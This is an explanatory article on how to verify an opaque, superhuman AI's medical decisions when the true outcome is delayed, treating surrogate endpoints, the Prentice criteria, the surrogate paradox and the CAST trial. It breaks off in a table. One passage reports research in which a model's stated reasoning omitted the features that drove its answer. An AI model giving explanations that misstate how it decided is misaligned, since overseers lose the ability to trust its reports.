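# Verifying Superhuman AI Decisions When Outcomes Are Delayed or Measured by Proxy

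## What makes these decisions hard to verify?

Verifying a decision means showing that it leads to better results than the decision someone would otherwise have made. This is hard when an AI decides for reasons no human can follow, and when the result that matters arrives years later or nobody measures it directly.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI choose the treatment for each patient who survives a heart attack. The AI uses the patient's scans, blood tests and medical history to pick a combination of drugs, doses and procedures. For some patients, it picks a combination that none of the hospital's cardiologists would have chosen, and they cannot work out why. The hospital wants more heart attack patients to be alive in five years, so five-year survival is the true outcome, the result that the decision should improve. The AI and the cardiologists' own way of prescribing are both decision policies,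 which are rules, human or machine, that pick an action for each case. The hospital needs to know which policy keeps more patients alive.

There are three ways to check whether an AI's treatment plan is good. One is to follow the AI's reasons and judge whether they are good. Another is to wait five years and count the surviving patients. The third is to use a proxy, which is anything measured in place of the true outcome because it is earlier, cheaper or easier to observe. Cholesterol after six weeks would be a proxy, and so would a senior cardiologist's rating of the plan.

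### Following the reasons

Checking a decision-maker's reasons works when the checker knows more, as when a consultant reviews a junior doctor's plan. It also works when good reasons are hard to find but easy to check, as in mathematics. Neither condition holds in the heart-attack case. The AI weighs dozens of uncertain facts about the patient, and a cardiologist who could tell in each case whether it had weighed them correctly would have little need for the AI.

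Suppose, as a simplification, that each patient has two possible treatments and exactly one is right. The AI picks the right one for 90% of patients and the cardiologist for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is then right and the cardiologist wrong for 18% of all patients, and the reverse is true for 8%, so they disagree on 26%. If the hospital overrules the AI whenever the cardiologist disagrees with it, 80% of patients get the right treatment, the same as if the cardiologist had decided alone.

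This is a case of what philosophers call the track-record argument, which says that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own weaker reasons into its verdict lowers your accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the argument to machines but rejects total deference, partly because an opaque system shows no hesitation or visible slip in reasoning when it goes wrong. Lange proposes that people defer by default but hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly never considered. That seems sensible for a cardiologist who has just learned something about the patient that is missing from the records. It doesn't solve the hospital's problem, though, because someone must already have measured the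 AI's performance to know that it is validated or reliable, and the 90% in the example has to come from something other than the cardiologist's opinion.

The hospital could ask the AI to explain its decision, but a fluent explanation does not necessarily show how the AI reached it, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, points out. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research in which a model's stated reasoning left out the features that had driven its answer. It concludes that nobody should trust a record of reasoning just by inspecting it, and that one has to change something and compare the results. Explanations that a separate tool constructs afterwards only approximate what the system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts this but argues that approximations can still make a team of clinician and AI more accurate.

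Checking the reasons behind decisions can expose some bad policies early. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. Anyone who saw that pattern would know not to let the network decide whom to send home, before any patient died as a result. It is harder to justify approving a decision this way, since a decision can look reasonable to every reader and still be worse than the alternative.

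### Why an expert's rating is a proxy

Because researchers cannot follow the AI's reasons, they often ask experts to grade its answers. This may be adequate if the AI is no better than the experts, but if it is better, a low grade may reflect a mistake by either the AI or the expert, and researchers cannot tell which from the grade alone. The grade is then a proxy like cholesterol. It is available within days, but someone still has to show that it is linked to survival.

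Brodeur and colleagues published a comparison of a large language model with physicians in *Science* in April 2026. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians who did not know the source of each answer reviewed 76 emergency department cases. At triage, they judged the model's diagnosis correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), had criticised multiple-choice tests for their unclear relation to real clinical work. The newer test is closer to that work, but Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was second-opinion diagnosis and did not include real-time decisions or managing patients.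 The reviewers' grades are a proxy for correct diagnosis, which is itself a proxy for the patient's later health. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials.

Ratings also reward qualities that may have little to do with helping patients. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by an AI called CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the same case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials. On a subset of 22 cases, they rated CaBot higher on all four scales: overall quality of the diagnoses, justification for each, citations, and how well the text engaged learners.

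When an automated grader replaces a physician, physician judgment is still the standard. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) recommends that developers whose grader falls short fine-tune it on physician-scored answers, the only strategy it compared that consistently reached physician-level agreement. A grader that agrees with physicians that closely will presumably share many of their blind spots.

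In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied managers at a major US hospital who were evaluating five machine-learning tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them out. One likely reason is that a label may record only what one reviewer thought someone should have done, and another reviewer might have labelled the same case differently, as Helzner (2026) observes in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

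### Comparing outcomes without understanding them

Counting survivors doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but one patient's survival is weak evidence about whether a decision was good. Helzner describes an insurance claim that looks routine, goes to ordinary handling and then becomes expensive for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The decision was good even though the outcome was bad, and the reverse also happens. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) concludes that people should judge such decisions in advance by the rigour of their premises, which is a form of process-based review. The alternative is to compare two policies over many patients instead of judging single decisions.

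We need to estimate the treatment effect, which is the average difference in a measure caused by using one treatment or policy instead of another. For survival, *Y*(AI) is 1 if a patient would be alive after five years under the AI's policy and 0 if not, and *Y*(doctors) is defined the same way for the doctors' policy. The treatment effect is the average of *Y*(AI) − *Y*(doctors) over all patients. We can't observe both values for the same patient, because each patient is treated under only one policy. Comparing patients whom doctors assigned to the AI with patients they treated themselves is also unreliable, because doctors may have kept the difficult cases.

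A randomised comparison deals with this by assigning each patient to a policy at random. On average, the two groups then match in age, severity of the heart attack and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If 900 of 1,000 patients are alive in the AI's group and 880 of 1,000 in the doctors' group, the estimated effect is two percentage points, with some uncertainty due to chance.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to know how the AI chose. According to a 2019 argument in medical ethics, careful testing deserves more weight than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and why lithium steadies mood remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible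 would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed this to be false. Researchers expected high-dose vitamins to prevent disease, but they stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate (a form of vitamin A) were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group. Experienced doctors also can't always say what drives their judgement of a particular patient. On this view, choosing a less accurate policy because its reasons are easier to understand means accepting avoidable deaths.

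A trial covers only the cases and the period it studied. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes an editor's summary from *Science* about machine-learning models that performed perfectly on one dataset, even one from a large international trial, and then fell to chance level in independent trials. And while a drug remains the same molecule, a hospital's supplier may replace its AI several times before the five-year results come in, so the results would describe a system that nobody uses any more. The lack of an explanation makes these limits more serious, because someone who knows why a treatment works can make an educated guess about which patients it won't work for.

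The reply limits the argument more than it refutes it. Under the argument's own recommendations, a system should be used only for tasks where tests have established its accuracy, and re-checked as clinical conditions change. It should also be compared with standard care in trials that measure clinically meaningful results, so the argument does not justify trusting an opaque policy because of its results on a proxy.

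### The price of waiting

Such trials are large. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard approximation for the number of people in each arm (each of the two groups) is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions with the outcome in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Suppose that 5% of patients die under the doctors' policy and 6% under the AI's. To detect that rise the hospital needs about 8,150 people per arm, and it must follow them for years. Now take a proxy, say the share of patients who reach a target cholesterol level, and let it move from 50% to 55%. About 1,560 people per arm are enough, and the answer arrives in weeks.

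Whether a proxy reduces the number of people a trial needs depends on the treatment moving the proxy further than it moves the death rate, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. If the proxy moved by a single point, from 50% to 51%, the trial would need some 39,200 people per arm, far more than a trial that measured deaths. Trials using proxies can be smaller because treatments often shift proxies a good deal. A laboratory value on a continuous scale can reduce the number further, since detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes only about 63 people per arm.

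Comparing two policies is also harder because the AI and the cardiologists will often choose the same treatment. If they agree on four patients in five, and the AI's choice doubles deaths from 5% to 10% among the rest, the overall death rate rises only from 5% to 6%. The hospital could randomise fewer patients by including only those about whom the two disagree. It would then need roughly 430 per arm, which would mean screening about 4,300 patients, and it would still have to wait for the deaths to occur.

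A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that replaces the true outcome in a clinical trial. *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates that between 20% and 80% of published trials use one as their primary outcome; the range is so wide because definitions differ. Trialists use surrogates to save time, and also because measuring the real endpoint may be "unduly invasive, uncomfortable or expensive", as the biostatistician Ross Prentice remarked in 1989 (quoted in *Predictions as Surrogates*, 2025). The same substitution occurs outside medicine. For instance, economists used short-term employment and earnings to estimate the long-term effects of a Californian job-training programme.

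### Fast fields and slow ones

In some fields, the true outcome is quick and unambiguous, so people can fairly easily verify the decisions of an AI that is more capable than they are. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, even if the reasoning is unfamiliar, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. In Go, the final position decides the winner within hours. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. People can test such a program further by having it play a thousand more games.

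In drug development, an AI's decisions can take years to test. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib and to choose the protein it blocks. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that patients typically survive for two to four years after diagnosis. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in the article that the company can get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test that normally precedes approval. According to Proffitt, the last patient is due to enroll by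 November 2028 and initial results are due by December 2029, ten years after the AI chose the target.

The evidence so far is a proxy, forced vital capacity, which is the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. In a July statement, Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the Phase 2a trial randomised 71 patients to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial's primary objective was safety.

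The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, too few patients and too short a time to learn much about survival. If it splits them evenly between drug and placebo, and 15% of the placebo group die within the year, it could reliably detect a benefit only if the drug cut deaths to about 5.5%. Most trials in this disease use the change in vital capacity over a year as their main measure. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* gives two reasons: decline in capacity is associated with a higher risk of death, and researchers consider trials with death as the endpoint impracticable. It cites an analysis of 1,819 patients from ten trials, in which each 2.5% relative decline over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. That association doesn't establish whether a drug that preserves lung capacity also postpones death. In 1989, Prentice proposed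 criteria intended to address this gap.

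## What must a proxy satisfy within a single trial?

In the 1980s, the usual definitions of a surrogate endpoint required a close statistical relationship with the true outcome, and sometimes a biological reason to expect one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter requirement, that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The AI and the cardiologists must therefore differ on survival if and only if they differ on the surrogate. Prentice considered also requiring information about the size of the difference, but chose the yes-or-no version because it would be easier to apply.

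Let *Z* be the policy (AI or doctors), *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. In the hospital's case, *S* records whether a patient has reached a target cholesterol level after six weeks, and *T* whether the patient is alive after five years. Write *f*(*T* | *Z*) for the distribution of *T* among patients under policy *Z*. Prentice's definition is then

*f*(*S* | *Z*) = *f*(*S*) if and only if *f*(*T* | *Z*) = *f*(*T*)

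Checking this directly would take a long series of trials, to see whether the two tests always agreed. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four conditions that researchers can examine in one trial. These are the Prentice criteria:

1. *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*): the policy affects survival.
2. *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*): the policy affects cholesterol.
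3. *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*): cholesterol predicts survival.
4. *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*): among patients with the same cholesterol result, survival doesn't depend on the policy.

Prentice proposed only the last two as criteria. The others ensure that the trial has found effects for the surrogate to account for. The decisive condition is that *T* does not depend on *Z* once *S* is known. We can call this the capture condition, because Prentice wanted the surrogate to "capture" the whole relationship between treatment and outcome.

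### A proxy that carries the whole effect

Suppose 70% of the AI's patients reach the cholesterol target, against 50% of the doctors' patients. Under both policies, 90% of the patients who reach the target are alive after five years, and 60% of those who miss it. The survival rates are

AI: 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 81%

Doctors: 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 60% = 75%

In this calculation, the policy affects survival only by changing the share of patients who reach the target. For a proxy with two values, the effect on survival therefore equals the effect on the proxy multiplied by the difference in survival between its good and bad values, here 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or six percentage points. The effect on survival can be zero only if one of those factors is zero.

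Suppose the AI's drug combinations also cause internal bleeding, which lowers survival by eight percentage points whether or not the patient reaches the target. The AI's patients still have better cholesterol, and patients with good cholesterol are still more likely to survive, but only 73% of the AI's patients survive, compared with 75% under the doctors. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The capture condition rules out the paradox. This example violates the condition because survival still depends on the policy among patients who reach the target, with 82% surviving under the AI and 90% under the doctors.

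If a proxy has more than two values, the capture condition doesn't quite guarantee that a treatment effect on the proxy means an overall effect on the outcome. In an artificial dataset by Buyse and Molenberghs, the proxy has three categories, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the event. These rates are the same in both arms, so the capture condition holds. The treatment raises the share of patients in the lowest-risk category from 10% to 30%, but it also raises the share in the highest-risk category from 30% to 50%. These shifts cancel out, and 56% of patients have the event in each arm. Prentice assumed that such cancellation doesn't happen and thought the assumption was usually harmless, but wanted anyone who relied on it to justify it.

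Whether a proxy satisfies the criteria depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice noted that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. How much people smoke might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes to prevent it, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the disease in smokers.

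Even for a single kind of treatment, a suitable proxy can be hard to find. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in mammography trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women whose cancers fall outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It must also be strict enough that, once a woman has advanced cancer, her earlier screening makes no difference to her risk. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

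### Why the criteria are hard to establish

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the criteria to a trial of the drug interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which people gradually lose their sight. The true outcome was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the proxy was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The drug was harmful, as 54% of patients on interferon lost at least three lines, against 38% on placebo. It also worsened the proxy, and the proxy strongly predicted the outcome. All three results were statistically significant.

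Adjusting for the proxy tests the capture condition by comparing the arms among patients with the same six-month result. After this adjustment, the odds ratio for the effect of interferon fell from 1.93 to 1.44 and was no longer significant (*P* = 0.34). This doesn't show that the remaining effect is zero. Among patients whose sight had held up at six months, 9 of 40 on interferon (23%) lost three lines by the end of the year, compared with 9 of 65 on placebo (14%). That difference could be chance or harm that the proxy missed. Smaller trials are less likely to detect a remaining effect, so a researcher who treats non-significance as a pass will approve more bad proxies when trials are small.

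Larger trials reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. Suppose the hospital randomises 1,000 patients to each policy and the results match the 81% against 75% example exactly, with no difference in survival between the policies at either value of the proxy. The 95% confidence interval for the leftover effect would still run from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points, so the hospital couldn't rule out that the AI's plans cause three extra deaths per hundred patients in ways that don't involve cholesterol.

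Adjusting for the proxy can also bias the result, because the proxy is measured after treatment has begun. Randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, but the patients who reach the target under the AI may differ from those who reach it under the doctors. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and that 95% of the robust and 55% of the frail survive, whatever the policy or their cholesterol. Under the doctors, all the robust patients reach the target and all the frail ones miss it. Under the AI, all the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones reach it. Overall survival is 75% under both policies. Among patients at the target, however, 95% survive under the doctors and only 84% under the AI, because the AI's group includes frail patients. An analyst who adjusted for cholesterol could wrongly conclude that the AI was harming people.

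Adjusting for frailty as well would solve the problem here, but only if someone had measured it. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, point out that researchers often understand a biomarker too poorly to know which patient characteristics to adjust for. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) proves that the capture condition holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy and no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, or both the proxy and the outcome. Randomisation removes common causes of treatment and outcome, but not causes that the proxy and the outcome share, such as frailty.

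The criteria can also be checked only in a trial that has already measured *T*. By the time the hospital can check whether cholesterol captures the AI's effect on five-year survival, it has the survival results and doesn't need cholesterol to compare these two policies. The check is useful only if the hospital can use the proxy for later policies. Prentice hoped that a surrogate established for one mammography programme might serve for others like it. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a validated surrogate becomes questionable for a new treatment, particularly one that works by a different biological mechanism.

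### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, recognised that a non-significant result was weak support for a surrogate. They proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − *β*ₛ / *β*

Here *β* is the effect of treatment on the true outcome, and *β*ₛ is the same effect after adjusting for the surrogate. In the example comparing 81% with 75%, *β* is six percentage points and *β*ₛ is zero, so the proportion explained is 1. If three of the six points remained after adjustment, the proportion would be 0.5.

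Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. The trial lasted an average of 7.4 years. In their analysis, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, against 8.8% on placebo, which gives a log odds ratio of −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year reduced this to −0.131, so

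PE = 1 − (−0.131 / −0.261) ≈ 0.50

Cholesterol seemed to explain half of the drug's benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The paper concedes that this is too wide to be informative.

The interval is wide because the formula divides by *β*, so when *β* is small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the treatment effect should be at least four times its standard error for a reasonably precise estimate. In the cholestyramine trial it was just over twice its standard error. Even at four times, a trial of a perfect surrogate would have at most a 25% chance of showing that the surrogate explained more than three quarters of the effect. Effects this large relative to their standard error are rare in trials, and Buyse and Molenberghs question whether anyone needs a surrogate once a trial has measured the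 effect on the true outcome so precisely.

The proportion explained can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI raises survival by six points through cholesterol and lowers it by two through side effects. Then *β* is 4 and *β*ₛ is −2, so the proportion explained is 1.5. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) reports a value of 1.34 from real data for progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse) as a surrogate for overall survival in advanced ovarian cancer. For the same surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer, the estimate was 0.51, with an interval from −4.97 to 5.99.

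A low value doesn't necessarily count against the surrogate. A person's cholesterol varies from one test to the next, so adjusting for a single reading leaves part of the effect unexplained even when the capture condition is true. The value also depends on the scale. In a hypothetical example from Freedman and colleagues, a surrogate explains 50% of the effect on the log odds scale and 73% on the excess odds scale.

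Buyse and Molenberghs preferred to ask two separate questions. The first is how closely the proxy and the outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment, which statisticians call individual-level surrogacy. A single trial can estimate this fairly well because every patient contributes information. In the eye trial, patients who had lost two lines at six months had 18.5 times the odds of losing three lines at one year, after adjustment for treatment (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The proportion explained in the same trial was 0.45 (interval −0.30 to 4.35). The second question is how well an effect on the proxy predicts an effect on the outcome, which is called trial-level surrogacy. A single trial supplies only one data point for it.

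Strong individual-level surrogacy helps a doctor see which patients are in danger, but it doesn't show that improving the proxy will help them. In the example with robust and frail patients, cholesterol has no influence on anyone's survival, yet under the doctors' care the odds of surviving are more than 15 times as high for patients who reach the target as for those who miss it. Buyse and Molenberghs mention a real case in patients with AIDS, where a fall in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, repeatedly predicted shorter survival but did not qualify as a valid surrogate for survival.

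### Sorting patients by what would have happened

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different approach in 2002, called principal stratification. It groups patients into principal strata by the pair of proxy values each patient would have under the two policies, *S*(AI) and *S*(doctors). If no patient reaches the cholesterol target only under the doctors, the hospital has three groups: 50% of patients would reach the target under either policy, 20% only under the AI, and 30% under neither. The policy doesn't affect which group a patient belongs to, so comparing the policies within a group is fair, unlike comparing them among patients with the same observed cholesterol.

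On this approach, a proxy is a principal surrogate if the policy has no effect on survival among patients whose proxy it doesn't change. According to Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the proxy to predict the outcome well in a later study that measures only the proxy. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, add that a large enough effect on the proxy should always come with an effect on the outcome. In the example with robust and frail patients, cholesterol would fail that requirement because the frail patients whom the AI brings to the target are no more likely to survive.

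Nobody can observe both proxy values for the same patient. If a patient reaches the target under the AI, the hospital doesn't know whether that patient would also have reached it under the doctors. The table shows two possible sets of survival rates, and both fit every number in the 81% against 75% example.

| Who reaches the target | Share of patients | Possibility A: survival under doctors → AI | Possibility B: survival under doctors → AI |
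|---|---|---|---|
| Under either policy | 50% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| Only under the AI | 20% | 60% → 90% | 45% → 90% |
| Under neither policy | 30% | 60% → 60% | 70% → 60% |
| All patients | 100% | 75% → 81% | 75% → 81% |

In both cases, the hospital would see 90% survival at the target and 60% below it under either policy, so the capture condition would seem to hold perfectly. In possibility B, though, the AI lowers survival by ten percentage points among the 30% of patients who would miss the target under both policies, without changing their cholesterol result. The hospital can't see this because the doctors' patients who miss the target include two groups, with survival rates of 45% and 70%, that together average 60%. Wolfson and Henn explain that, without further assumptions, even an infinitely large trial could not recover the survival rates within each group.

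Some of the assumptions are reasonable in particular fields. In a trial of an HIV vaccine, almost nobody on placebo has an HIV-specific immune response, so researchers know one of the two proxy values for nearly everyone. They must still estimate how strongly each person on placebo would have responded to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens predict this from a characteristic measured at the start of the trial, and assume that the characteristic gives no further information about the risk of infection once the response is known. The hospital's problem is harder, because cholesterol varies widely under both policies. Some heart attack patients will also die before the six-week test and have no proxy value.

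### What the criteria still contribute

The Prentice criteria are more useful for rejecting a proxy than for approving one. If patients with the same cholesterol result clearly differ in survival between policies, the hospital shouldn't use cholesterol as a proxy for survival. It doesn't need to know whether the difference comes from side effects, noisy measurements or a different mix of patients.

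Before it runs a trial, the hospital can also look for ways the capture condition might fail. Doctors can see which drugs and procedures the AI picks, even if they can't follow its reasons, and can list ways these might affect survival without changing cholesterol. These treatments might lower blood pressure, prevent clots, cause bleeding or damage the kidneys. That makes cholesterol alone a poor candidate, however well it predicts survival. A combination of measurements might do better, and Prentice allowed *S* to be a history of several measurements. He thought data could test the condition, but that a biological argument would usually be necessary too.

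Prentice was still "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met the definition, and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Its intervention and control groups differed substantially in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from coronary heart disease did not differ as expected. One explanation Prentice offered is that lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full benefit and may never make up for the earlier exposure. A patient whose cholesterol has just fallen to a given level may be at higher risk than one who has been at that level for decades.

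Researchers also reuse the results of Prentice criteria tests in analyses that combine several trials. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, lacked data on individual patients, so they used published tests to work out how strongly relapses, brain lesions and worsening disability were correlated in people with multiple sclerosis. Such tests require records of both the surrogate and the true outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, therefore advise trial teams that use a surrogate as their main measure to consider collecting the true outcome as well.

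## How did surrogate endpoints mislead regulators?

The surrogate paradox has occurred with real drugs, some of which regulators had approved. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet published definitions, including that of a principal surrogate. A regulator may know that a drug improves the surrogate and that improving the surrogate helps patients, but still be unable to tell whether the drug helps or harms them.

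In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three sources of the surrogate paradox. The treatment may cause harm through a pathway that doesn't involve the proxy, the proxy and the outcome may share a cause, or the proxy may improve in people who don't benefit from that improvement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents these as questions to ask about any new surrogate and describes the answers as a matter of judgement.

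### How a better proxy can come with worse survival

The earlier example in which the AI's drug combinations cause bleeding shows harm that bypasses the proxy. Suppose now that the bleeding is most common at the high doses that bring patients to the cholesterol target, so that the AI's patients survive at a rate of 80% if they reach the target and 55% if they miss it:

AI: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 55% = 72.5%

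Survival under the doctors is still 75%. Better cholesterol raises survival by six percentage points and bleeding lowers it by 8.5, but the hospital could not detect this harm from the cholesterol results.

A common cause can produce the same reversal. In the example with robust and frail patients, the AI brings 40% of the frail ones to the target. If forcing down a frail patient's cholesterol cuts their chance of survival from 55% to 45%, overall survival is 73% under the AI and 75% under the doctors. Yet among the AI's patients, 81% of those at the target survive, compared with 55% of the others, because most patients at the target are robust.

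The last source is easiest to see with a proxy that has many values, such as a fitness score. Suppose every patient would score 50 under the doctors. Under the AI, 80% of patients gain 5 points and 20% lose 10, so the average rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A gain from 50 to 55 raises a patient's chance of survival by only 2 percentage points, while a fall from 50 to 40 lowers it by 30. Overall survival therefore falls by 4.4 percentage points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4.4). This can happen without side effects or a common cause, because the average score doesn't show who gained and who lost.

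*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, taken from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. For the hospital they are:

1. Under either policy, patients with higher proxy values are more likely to survive.
2. For every value *s*, the share of patients above *s* is at least as large under the AI as under the doctors: *P*(*S*(AI) > *s*) ≥ *P*(*S*(doctors) > *s*).
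3. Among patients with the same proxy value, the AI's patients are at least as likely to survive as the doctors' patients.

These conditions are enough because switching from the doctors to the AI can be split into two steps. The first step gives the doctors' patients the AI's proxy results but keeps the doctors' survival rate at each result. Survival can't fall in this step because of the first two conditions. The second step replaces the doctors' survival rates with the AI's, and survival can't fall because of the third condition.

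The third condition loosens the capture condition by letting the AI help patients in ways the proxy misses, but not harm them in such ways. The bleeding example violates it, because 80% of the AI's patients at the target survive, compared with 90% of the doctors'. So does the frail-patient example, at 81% compared with 95%. The fitness example violates the second condition, because the share of patients scoring above 45 falls from 100% to 80%.

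The hospital could check the second condition within weeks by comparing the whole spread of scores instead of the averages. The third, like the capture condition, requires survival data, so proxy results alone can't rule out the paradox without further assumptions. Even if average survival rises, some patients whose proxy improved may be worse off. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues worked out limits on the size of that group in 2021.

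### Heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have ventricular arrhythmias, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs that suppressed them well, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Nobody had completed a trial testing whether the drugs reduced deaths. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

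The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the drugs in heart attack survivors whose arrhythmias caused mild symptoms or none. The *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 in whom one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the proxy.

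The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early. According to a summary of the final results in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with about 370 patients per arm would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Measuring the true outcome was not especially slow or expensive in this case.

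Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. In the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, and 17 died of other cardiac causes, compared with 5. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched only for those would have missed the danger.

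The drugs seem to have caused harm that the proxy did not capture, though the investigators could not explain how. A common cause may have contributed, because a badly damaged heart could produce both the extra beats and the deaths. It is less likely that the proxy improved in the wrong people, since all the randomised patients had responded to a drug.

The investigators continued testing moricizine in CAST-II and changed the entry rules to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they stopped that trial early too because too many patients on moricizine died of cardiac causes in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

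CAST refuted the belief that suppressing extra beats after a heart attack saves lives. It did not directly show that the approved use of the drugs was wrong, because it did not test the patients for whom the FDA had approved them. The preliminary report left open whether the results applied to those patients.

### Similar failures in other treatments

Fleming and DeMets collected further cases in which a treatment improved the proxy without improving survival:

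| Treatment | Effect on the proxy | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine, for atrial fibrillation | 50% of patients in normal rhythm after a year, against 25% without it | 2.9% died, against 0.8% |
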